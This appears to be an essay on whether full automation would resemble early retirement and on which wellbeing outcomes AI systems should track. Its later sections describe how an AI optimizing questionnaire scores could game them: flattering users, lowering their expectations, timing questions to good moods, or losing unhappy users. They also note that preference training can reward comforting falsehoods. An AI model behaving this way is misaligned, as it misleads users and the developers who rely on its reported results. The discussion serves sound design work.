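Someone who never worked after 25 could spend sixty years without a job, three times as long as a typical retirement. The mood benefits of retirement may fade within a few years, so it matters whether people also get used to the drawbacks of not working. Unemployed people mostly don't get used to them. Clark (2006), in *A Note on Unhappiness and Unemployment Duration*, found little sign of adaptation in three large European surveys. Oesch and Lipps compared Germans' life satisfaction in their first year of unemployment with later years, holding household income constant. On a scale from 0 to 10, the drop in satisfaction was only 0.07 points smaller in later years for women and 0.13 for men, and only the men's difference was statistically significant. Past unemployment didn't make being unemployed easier either.

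This is evidence against the view that people will adapt to automation simply because time passes. But most of these Germans were still supposed to be looking for work, and failing to meet that expectation for ten years may feel quite different from having leisure that others accept.

### Income that people can count on

A pension is usually modest but permanent, whereas the investments and transfers that would replace wages might pay more but be less certain. The Dutch men whose promised pensions shrank could make up the loss by working longer, but people could not do that if machines did all the work.

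Unemployed people lose more than income. In surveys of Europeans aged 18 to 65 conducted between 2002 and 2017, Hajdu and Hajdu found that unemployed people were about 1.3 points less satisfied with their lives than working people, on a scale from 0 to 10. After adjustment for household income, relative income, family situation and many other traits, the gap was still almost one point. This comparison does not prove that unemployment caused the remaining gap, and some of it may reflect worry about future income.

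### When everyone stops at once

Balwit's suggestion that people would not feel singled out if nobody worked resembles an older idea in economics, the social-norm hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, unemployment hurts less where it is common, because unemployed people are less likely to face disapproval from neighbours and can blame the economy instead of themselves.

The best-known support comes from *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003), which used seven rounds of a British survey. Unemployed people reported better wellbeing when more people in their region were out of work, or when their partner or others in their household were. The pattern was far stronger for men.

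Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany*, found a similar difference between the sexes. They plotted the gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people against the unemployment rate in each German state:

> men's gap = 1.92 − 0.03 × unemployment rate (%)
>
> women's gap = 0.86 + 0.02 × unemployment rate (%)

For men, the fitted gap is 1.77 points at 5% unemployment and 1.32 points at 20%. Extending the line would bring the gap to zero at 64% unemployment, but the data stop below 25%, and the unemployment rate explains only 15% of the variation in men's gaps. Women's gap was, if anything, wider where unemployment was high.

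Employed men were less satisfied with their lives where unemployment was high, so a narrower gap does not necessarily mean that unemployed men were better off. In one of Clark and colleagues' two main analyses, unemployed men were also less satisfied there, but by a smaller amount. In the other, they were slightly more satisfied, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hardly anyone would have a job under full automation, so what matters is how satisfied unemployed people are, and these results do not clearly show that they are more satisfied where unemployment is high.

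The strongest support for the hypothesis comes from much smaller areas. In *Staying Down with the Joneses*, Howley and Knight (2021) used a 36-point scale to compare psychological wellbeing across English neighbourhoods of about 1,500 residents. Unemployed people scored 1.86 points lower than employed people where 4% of working-age adults were involuntarily out of work, but only 0.52 points lower where 56% were. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, the estimates imply that the gap shrinks from 0.29 points to 0.02. Unemployed men scored higher in absolute terms, not just relative to employed men, in neighbourhoods with more joblessness, but unemployed women did not. People over 45 seemed to benefit more than younger people.

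These neighbourhoods come closer to a world without work than any German state does. But Howley and Knight had only one measurement of joblessness for each neighbourhood, so they could not see how people reacted as it rose, and they do not claim to have found a causal effect. People in poor neighbourhoods may also have had worse jobs to lose, which would make unemployment less painful there regardless of what the neighbours thought.

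Other researchers found that losing a job hurts no less where unemployment is common. Oesch and Lipps followed more than 8,000 moves into unemployment in Germany between 1984 and 2010. From 2000 to 2005, unemployment averaged less than 6% in Bavaria and more than 16% in Saxony, yet in both states people who lost their jobs became about 10% less satisfied with their lives. German women suffered more from unemployment where it was high. *Well-being and unemployment during the Great Recession*, which followed 15,798 people in Britain, reports that the social-norm effect, which makes unemployment easier to bear where it is common, disappeared from high-unemployment districts during the recession.

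Hajdu and Hajdu tested the hypothesis that unemployment hurts less where it is common, and found the opposite for life satisfaction. They compared each of 137 European regions with itself as unemployment rose and fell, and accounted for lasting regional differences in how much unemployment hurts. Without that adjustment, generous benefits in high-unemployment regions could make it look as if unemployment hurts less because it is common. With it, a rise of 10 percentage points in unemployment widened the gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people by 0.26 points, or about a quarter. The gap in happiness did not change significantly. The standard method, without the adjustment, had supported the hypothesis in the happiness data, so some earlier support may also have come from the method.

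Social norms could still matter, because the unemployment rate is a poor measure of them. Hajdu and Hajdu cite studies in which people believed more strongly in a duty to work where unemployment was high. Studies that measure the norm of working directly tend to find that unemployed people suffer more where it is stronger. In Switzerland, for example, unemployed people were less satisfied in communities where more people had voted to cut unemployment benefits. *Socialism, Identity and the Well-Being of Unemployed Women* (2024) compares women from East and West Germany and concludes that failing to meet this norm can make unemployment worse for women too.

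The social norm to work may affect retirees too. Howley and Knight cite a study of 45 countries in which a strong norm to work lowered retirees' wellbeing relative to employed people's. The benefits of retirement may therefore depend partly on living in a society that approves of it. Mass unemployment does not seem to produce that approval by itself. People accept that a 67-year-old need not work because law and custom have long allowed it. Full automation would feel like retirement only if people came to accept the same of a 30-year-old.

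### When there is no job to go back to

A shortage of jobs may explain why unemployment hurts more when it is common. When Hajdu and Hajdu separated unemployed people by whether they were looking for work, a 10-percentage-point rise in unemployment widened the satisfaction gap by 0.31 points for job seekers and 0.04 for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that poor prospects mainly hurt people who still hope for a job.

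Full automation would make job prospects as bad as they could be and looking for work pointless, and people might eventually stop trying. Long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired and no longer counted as unemployed. A 35-year-old who had trained for a profession might find giving up on it much harder.

Economists also disagree about whether paid work would disappear. Barnett and colleagues expect wages to collapse. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) expects wages to stay positive and, on average, to be higher than before AGI. In his model, AI can do any work but computing power remains scarce, so an hour of labour is worth the computing power it saves. People might keep doing some work that the economy could grow without, perhaps crafts or hospitality, because automating it would cost more than it was worth.

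That economy would not be fully automated, because people would still be cheaper for some tasks. Anyone who missed working could probably find paid work. But they would contribute very little to the economy, since labour's share of national income in Restrepo's model falls towards zero as computing power grows. Such a job might provide routine and company, but not the sense of being needed.

### Never having started

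Retirement studies leave out people who have never had a job, and unemployment research often does too. Oesch and Lipps, for example, included only people who had paid work when they were first interviewed. Yet automation may first affect many people by preventing them from starting a career.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But in occupations where AI can do much of the work, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. This gap had widened steadily since August 2025, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

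A report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (described in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report attributes the shortfall to people employers never hired, not to layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. The size of the shortfall depends on whether the earlier trend would have continued.

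Not everyone accepts that AI is responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the first version of the payroll study as soon as it appeared. In 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment has not noticeably fallen. However, a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

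None of these studies measures wellbeing. The 19% gap also doesn't show how many young people are out of work, because many may have found jobs in other occupations. But there are some signs of wider difficulty. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates* notes that recent American graduates now have a higher unemployment rate than the workforce as a whole, for the first time in over three decades. It also cites research in which a bad start to a career reduced people's earnings for years.

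Lower earnings would matter less if nobody lived on wages. Other consequences are harder to predict. People who never start work have no colleagues or professional identity to lose, but also no career to look back on. The effect on them is missing from the carry-over formula, although almost everyone would be in this group after a few decades of full automation.

The nearest precedent may be the end of child labour. Barnett and colleagues use it to argue that societies can adapt. Children on traditional farms often helped from the age of five. As machines made families richer, parents stopped relying on their children's wages, and countries came to see childhood as a time for education and play. This shows that a norm about who should work can reverse. But the change took much of two centuries, children had schools, and most expected to work later.

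### Testing the hopeful argument

The claim that full automation would be like early retirement for everyone rests on four premises:

1. Retirement leaves people at least as well off as work did.
2. Younger people, and people who did not want to stop, would react as retirees do.
3. Everyone would have a secure income.
4. People without jobs would not lose respect if nobody had one.

The evidence mostly suggests that retirement does no harm, at least to mood in the first few years. The main exception is memory, which declined among German women who retired earlier.

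The claim that everyone else would react like retirees is the weakest of the four. Pension studies reveal little about people who are younger or who wanted to keep working. Research on unemployment includes people who are both, and they report much lower life satisfaction.

On income, Barnett and colleagues point out that rich countries' public social spending has risen from less than 10% of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35% today, and argue that the wealthy have failed to prevent this despite having good reason to try. But governments made those choices while they depended on their citizens' labour. They might be less generous to people whose work they no longer needed, and retirement studies can't show whether they would be.

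The claim about respect remains unresolved. Pensioners' experience and the end of child labour suggest that societies can accept people who don't work, but European data give little reason to think that joblessness alone would quickly change norms about work.

### Testing the worried argument

The opposing argument, that people would suffer even if they had enough money, has three premises:

1. Losing a job does harm that money does not repair.
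2. That harm comes from the lack of work itself, and not from stigma or a failed search for another job.
3. People would not find enough to replace what work gave them.

Good evidence supports the claim that money is not enough for wellbeing. The satisfaction gap in Europe remains large after adjustment for income, and paid work in the Rohingya refugee camps improved wellbeing more than the same amount of cash did. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because lower pay probably explains a good part of the long-run harm after layoffs.

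Stigma explains only some of the remaining harm, since retirement closed only part of the satisfaction gap for long-term unemployed Germans. The refugees' gains suggest that doing something useful can also help directly. Nobody knows how the effects of stigma and useful activity would compare in a rich society where machines met every need.

The most uncertain point is whether people would find substitutes for work. German retirees took up more gardening and repairs, while older people in rural China became less active. Wages encourage people to take jobs, and Marinescu worries that nothing comparable would encourage them to pursue whatever makes their lives worth living. She also argues that meaning comes more from a person's attitude than from the task, citing a film character who takes pride in cleaning public toilets. If she is right, people could find meaning in unpaid activities too,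 though some would need help to start.

Marinescu also lists dangers identified by Danaher that have less to do with losing work. AI might capture people's attention for profit, make the world harder to understand, or manipulate their choices. People could suffer from all three while still employed, and studies of retirement provide no evidence about them.

### A verdict on each finding

| Finding about retirement | Under full automation |
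|---|---|
| Relief from strain | Likely to hold for people leaving hard jobs |
| More sense of purpose | Holds if people disliked their work or find a good substitute |
| Slightly better mood at first | Holds if income is secure and society accepts not working |
| Mixed effects on memory and thinking | Unknown for young people, with some risk for older people |
| Little average effect on deaths | Unknown for young people, plausible near pension age |

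**Relief from strain** is the easiest finding to carry over because it depends least on age or social norms. A 30-year-old warehouse worker with a sore back and too little sleep would probably benefit from stopping work for much the same reasons as a 62-year-old. But the average benefit would be smaller than in some retirement studies, because full automation would also end many comfortable jobs. People who had never worked would have no job strain to relieve.

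**Purpose** depends much more on who stops working. If people like those who gained 0.32 SD in the American study made up a quarter of the workforce, an average loss of only 0.11 SD among everyone else would cancel their gain. Surgeons, teachers and others who find purpose in their jobs could easily lose more than that, unless they found something else that mattered to them.

**Mood** could improve or worsen, and the possible loss is larger than the likely gain. Retirement reduced depressive symptoms by about an eighth of an SD, whereas unemployed people in Hajdu and Hajdu's data were about 0.4 SD less satisfied with life than employed people. These are different measures, and the second is not a causal estimate, but a population that felt unemployed would probably have a much worse mood than one that felt retired. Even if the conditions for an early improvement were met, nobody knows whether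 it would last for decades.

**Cognition** may be at greater risk among the young than retirement studies can show. If Rohwedder and Willis are right that expecting to retire early discourages learning, a 20-year-old who never expected to work would have even less reason to learn, at an age when most people are still acquiring skills. But young people might also study subjects they enjoyed instead of ones that led to a job. The German losses are a reasonable warning for older people, though those who kept up demanding activities might avoid them.

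The findings on **mortality** are the hardest to extend to young people. The extra deaths among American men at 62 came largely from lung disease, which rarely kills people at 30. Suicide is a more relevant danger at that age. Howley and Knight cite research in which suicide was less common among unemployed people in areas with high unemployment, but Hajdu and Hajdu cite studies of health and mortality in which unemployed people fared worse where unemployment was higher. The Norwegian and French results make a large change in the average death rate unlikely for people close to pension age, provided their income is secure. Those in dangerous jobs might live longer if they could stop working.

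## What AI systems aiming at wellbeing should track

People already bring their relationship troubles, bad habits and hard decisions to AI systems. Under full automation, these systems might also help people fill the time they used to spend working, and developers would need to know whether this help did any good. The easiest signal to collect is whether people like a system's answers, but people can like answers that don't help them.

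### Why no single measure will do

Outcomes can move in opposite directions in the same people. German women who retired earlier had better health but worse memory and mental speed, so a system that tracked only their health would have missed the loss. Similarly, Marinescu notes that women's life satisfaction declined over several decades while their economic position improved.

Chatbots can have mixed effects too. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned some people to discuss personal topics and let others discuss whatever they liked. Those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than the others, but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

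Early gains can fade, as the improvement in mood after retirement probably does. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of an AI model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a short conversation every weekday over four weeks. On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. The warm versions also improved mood more during each conversation, but this benefit shrank too.

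By the end of the month, the warm versions had not measurably improved people's emotional health. The difference from the cold versions was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD, so the study was large enough to detect even a modest benefit. People who discussed their emotions found the conversations more engaging at first than people who debated British politics did, but their emotional health was 0.06 SD worse after four weeks.

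Averages can also hide people who are coming to harm. In the same trial, average ratings made the AI look popular, but 23% of participants grew more upset at parting from it while liking it less, a pattern that resembles the early stages of dependence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person developed this pattern.

### Nine outcomes to measure

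The OECD's guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing, which many national statistics offices follow, distinguish how people judge their lives, how they feel, and whether they find what they do worthwhile. These correspond to the first three rows of the table. The other six rows cover things people may not notice or may be unable to report accurately.

| Outcome | Instrument | How often | How a system could game it |
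|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Satisfaction With Life Scale, or one question scored 0 to 10 | Every six months | Ask after a pleasant conversation, or lower people's expectations |
| Mood | Short questions at random moments for a week | Every three months | Flatter or distract people just before they answer |
| Purpose | The seven questions from the American retirement study | Every six months | Persuade people that trivial activities matter |
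| Depressive symptoms | EURO-D, or a short clinical questionnaire | Every three months | Teach people to describe symptoms as normal |
| Fluid cognition | Word recall and a speed test, with new items each time | Once a year | Coach people on the tests |
| Sleep and activity | A wearable device, plus a diary of demanding activities | One week every three months | Reward time in bed or steps |
| Social contact | Questions about friends and family, plus a loneliness scale | Every three months | Count chats with AI, or prompt empty messages |
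| Deaths by group | Official death records | Once a year, pooled over several years | Turn away ill people, or lose track of those who leave |
| Choice | Questions about whether people chose their situation and could change it, plus trial attempts to leave | Every three months | Offer options that nobody can really use |

AI systems should measure life satisfaction and mood separately because unemployment seems to affect life satisfaction much more than mood. They should also ask separately about purpose, since satisfied people can still feel that nothing they do matters. Depressive symptoms overlap with mood, but depression scales have clinical cutoffs that identify people who may need treatment.

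AI systems should test fluid cognition directly, because people who sleep well and see the doctor less may not realise that their memory is getting worse. Testing more than once a year would add little, since the expected changes are slow and people get better at the tests with practice. Sleep and activity change soon after people stop work, so they can give an early warning. Activity tracking should include mental exercise, which a step count leaves out.

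AI systems should track both time spent with others and loneliness, because how much company people have doesn't always match how lonely they feel. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also spent less time with others. A system that tracked only loneliness would have recorded an improvement and missed the drop in contact. Tracking only contact would wrongly flag a hermit who is content.

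Persuasion can't change death records, but deaths are too rare to guide quick decisions. At the death rates that followed the Pennsylvania layoffs, a one-year trial would record about 52 deaths among 10,000 men who had lost their jobs and 37 among 10,000 who had not. The difference of 15 would have a margin of error of about 18, so researchers could mistake even this 40% increase for chance. They would have to pool several years of data and then look separately at vulnerable groups, such as unmarried men.

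AI systems should track whether people have a choice, partly because people forced out of work tend to fare worse than those who choose to leave. Choice also protects people when the other measures are wrong. Someone who can easily switch the system off or return to their old routine doesn't have to wait for a researcher to discover the harm.

Most of these intervals are shorter than those in retirement studies, which can miss a short-lived benefit. People should also answer an extra round of questions just before and after a major change, such as leaving their last job.

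### How scores can rise while lives do not improve

An AI system that optimizes people's scores on a wellbeing questionnaire could raise them by improving people's lives, but there are easier ways. It could ask when people are in a good mood. It could also encourage them to expect less, so that a man who has given up on making friends rates a lonely life 7 out of 10.

It could even raise the average by losing unhappy users. Suppose that 80 people rate their lives at 7 and 20 people rate theirs at 3:

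> before: (80 × 7 + 20 × 3) ÷ 100 = 6.2
>
> after half of the unhappy people leave: (80 × 7 + 10 × 3) ÷ 90 ≈ 6.6

Average wellbeing in a survey can rise because unhappy people stop answering, even if nobody's life has improved. Surveys can easily lose many of their respondents. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI characters to talk to, and only 439 of them answered again about a year later. The researchers adjusted their results for the kinds of people who dropped out, but that can't show what happened to the other 743.

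No one has to intend any of this. Developers commonly train AI models by showing people two answers, asking which they prefer, and making answers like the preferred one more likely. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous romantic signals. People would prefer the comforting reply "They're probably just busy" in most comparisons. Repeated for weeks, it could keep the person from facing the truth, but people rating single answers would never penalise that effect. Kirk and colleagues likewise conclude that ratings from single conversations overestimate how much people will like a warm AI later.

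Anderson and colleagues want developers to judge models by later outcomes, such as whether people regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. But an outcome may come weeks and hundreds of replies later, with no indication of which reply affected it. They suggest three ways to handle this. The cheapest is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A developer could also train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The most expensive option is to collect later outcomes and compare whole conversations.

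They would use follow-up surveys first to evaluate models and later, if the surveys prove valid, to train them. Training is the riskier step because a model trained on people's answers may learn to influence the answers instead of improving people's lives. Developers should therefore keep some of the nine measures out of training, and someone else should collect them. Cognition tests and death records are good candidates because flattery has no effect on them.

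### A weighted sum or a floor under each outcome

Even with honest measures, a system needs a rule for combining them. The most familiar is a weighted sum:

> overall score = sum, over all outcomes, of (weight × score on that outcome)

Under a floor rule, the system first rejects any plan that would leave an outcome below a set minimum, then chooses among the rest.

Suppose an assistant is helping a man of 45 who no longer works. In Plan A, he spends his evenings playing an absorbing game with an AI companion. In Plan B, he joins a choir and takes a difficult course. The table gives invented predictions for the following year on scales from 0 to 100, with a floor of 40 for each outcome.

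| Plan | Life satisfaction | Purpose | Social contact | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 70 | 25 | 60.0 |
| B | 65 | 60 | 50 | 58.3 |

The assistant would recommend Plan A with equal weights, but Plan B under the floor rule, because Plan A leaves the man with too little company.

Raising the weight on social contact to 40% and giving the other two outcomes 30% each would put Plan B ahead by 57.5 to 56.5. But if the game became slightly more absorbing and raised his life satisfaction from 85 to 90, Plan A would score 58 and lead again. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one outcome can always make up for a loss in another, and an optimizer will focus most on whichever outcome is easiest to raise.

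O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) defend a similar idea for whole economies in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that AI should help societies meet several minimum standards at once, none of which can substitute for another, instead of maximizing any single goal. They focus mainly on basic needs and environmental limits, but the reasoning applies equally to a person who has plenty of entertainment and no friends.

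Floors can also cause false alarms because scores are noisy. A man whose true score is 42 may score below a floor of 40. If a typical measurement error is 5 points, this will happen about 34% of the time. Waiting for two low scores in a row would cut false alarms to about 12% if the errors are independent, but it would also delay help for people who really are below the floor.

Some people start below a floor, and perhaps no available plan would lift them above it. A rule that strictly enforced the floor would then reject every plan, including ones that would help. A sensible fallback is to choose the plan that most reduces the worst shortfall.

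Floors also have to apply to individuals or small groups. If a service raises 90 people's scores by 2 points and lowers 10 people's scores by 10, the average still rises by 0.8 points. On balance, floors are the safer rule for a powerful optimizer, because they limit how much harm a badly chosen weight can do. Once a plan clears every floor, the person can decide what matters most.

### Why trends and simple comparisons mislead

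If a developer tracks the nine outcomes over time, an improvement doesn't by itself show that the assistant helped, because people often look for help when they feel worst. Suppose a woman's loneliness is usually about 50 on a 100-point scale. She signs up for an assistant in a bad week, when it has reached 70, and a month later it is back to 52. It might have fallen just as far without the assistant.

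Trends can also make a helpful system look harmful. If people's sense of purpose would normally fall by 8 points over ten years and an assistant limits the fall to 4, the trend is still downward even though the assistant helped. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether the chatbot caused the changes they recorded over four weeks. They suggest holidays or the time of year as other possible causes.

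Comparing users with non-users creates a different problem, because loneliness may push young people towards AI, just as illness pushes people into retirement. In November 2026 Gallup released a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier.

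The comparison could be misleading. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the other 800 use an AI companion.

| Group | People | Lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI companion | 300 | 100 | 33% |
| Do not | 700 | 100 | 14% |

Loneliness is more than twice as common among users of AI companions as among non-users, although AI has not made anybody lonely. If AI companions had ended the loneliness of 20 of the lonely users, 27% of users would still be lonely, nearly twice the share among non-users.

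Gallup's researchers say that their findings cannot determine whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. Век's *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the survey, reports that family finances, safety at home and close relationships had the strongest links with how young people rated their lives. Any of these might explain the link between loneliness and AI use. For example, an unhappy home could make a teenager both lonely and more likely to talk to AI.

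Asking young people what helps would not be enough either. Those who scrolled through online content when they felt lonely rated it about as helpful as others rated spending time with someone in person. Both groups may be right about how they felt at the time, but these ratings can't show which habit leaves people less lonely a year later.

### Offering help at random

The best way to find out how an assistant affects people is to offer it at random. A developer could invite users to join a study, then randomly choose who is offered a new kind of help now and who a year later. Researchers would measure the nine outcomes for everyone in both groups, including people who declined the help or stopped using it.

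The calculation is the same as in studies of pension ages. Suppose that 40% of the people who receive the offer use the help, that nobody else can get it, and that the average sense of purpose ends up 0.04 SD higher in the group with the offer:

> effect on people who use the help = 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 0.10 SD

The random offer of help is a better instrument than a pension age because chance alone decides who gets it, so any other differences between the two groups are due to luck. The offer must still affect people only through the help itself. If people in the waiting group felt cheated and their sense of purpose fell, the help would seem more effective than it was.

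Such a study would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 SD. That is far more than most psychologists could recruit, but a small fraction of the users of a popular assistant.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 Americans to have AI assistants blocked on their browsers for either one day or two weeks. Participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The two-week block reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD relative to the one-day block, and people saw others in person more often. It had no significant effect on mood or on wellbeing more generally.

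Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. In a world without work, people would already have lost the company of colleagues, and an assistant that answered every question well might remove many of their remaining reasons to talk to someone. A developer who measured success by how much people used the assistant would not learn that some people were better off using it less.

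Participants in the experiment knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. About 26% of the one-day group, who could earn $5.71 for complying, dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn $80. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results leave out anyone who would have missed it badly. Still, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD among those who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment ended, so it persisted after people could use AI again.

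Trials that randomise individuals should also survey their partners, because an assistant that keeps a man at home may affect his wife too. But a trial in which a few thousand people use an assistant can't show what happens when everybody does and social norms change. Randomising whole towns would come closer, though it would take far more money and time.

### What developers measure now

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, avoid flattery, and not encourage people to rely on it in ways they would reject on reflection. This rules out several easy ways to raise a satisfaction score, but the constitution does not include a way to check whether users' lives improve.

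Recent benchmarks test behaviour too. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used 48,540 conversations between ten leading models and simulated teenagers and adults. A judge model scored the results on 809 measures, such as whether the assistant helped a student reason or just did the homework. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Human experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and in 83% of cases most of them agreed with the judge.

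*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) presents an earlier benchmark of 1,229 questions across seven areas of life, including relationships, meaning and health. It also uses AI models as judges.

These tests are quick and can expose bad behaviour before a model reaches the public, but they can't show what happens to real people. A simulated user has no sleep or friendships that could suffer. Behaviour that looks supportive also may not help anyone, and the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial did not benefit their users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that researchers must eventually link the behaviour they score to outcomes in people.

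Trials on real people already use several of the instruments in the table. Kirk and colleagues, for example, measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing on established scales. But their trial lasted a month and the one by Zhao and colleagues lasted only two weeks, while people might use an assistant for decades.

### Paternalism, privacy and who sets the weights

An assistant that pursues people's long-term wellbeing may start to overrule them. A man might enjoy playing games with an AI companion every night and resent an assistant that keeps suggesting he join a choir. Anderson and colleagues propose making long-term wellbeing an optional mode. People would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think with them or challenge them. It would have to explain any disagreement in terms of their stated goals, and they could always overrule it.

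They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Floors make this worry more serious because they reflect someone else's idea of a minimum. As a compromise, a low score could reasonably trigger a question rather than an intervention. The assistant could tell the man that he has seen nobody for a month and ask whether he minds. If he doesn't, he can waive that floor. The floor for choice should be harder to waive, because people who give up the ability to change their situation can't correct that decision later.

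The measures also require sensitive data, such as records of someone's sleep, memory and mood. These records would interest insurers, advertisers and governments, and a system that held them could use them to manipulate that person. Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already train systems on engagement and approval, and that this can shape people's lives without anyone checking the results. Their point about current training is fair, but the new data would still carry these risks.

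Sampling reduces the risk. A company with 100 million users could run the 20,000-person study described above with 0.02% of them. Each participant could answer only some of the questionnaires, and an independent body could hold the answers and give the developer only group averages. However, people who consent may differ from those who refuse, so the results would strictly apply only to people like those who took part.

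Somebody also has to set the floors and weights. A developer that trains only on approval has already chosen to give it all of the weight. Above the floors, people should set the weights for their own lives, since one person may value company most and another achievement. The floors are a public matter, especially if a few assistants advise most of the population. O'Neill and colleagues recommend citizens' assemblies for decisions about AI, and such assemblies could discuss minimum standards. Majorities can still misjudge what minorities need, which is another reason to publish results by group and let people waive most floors.
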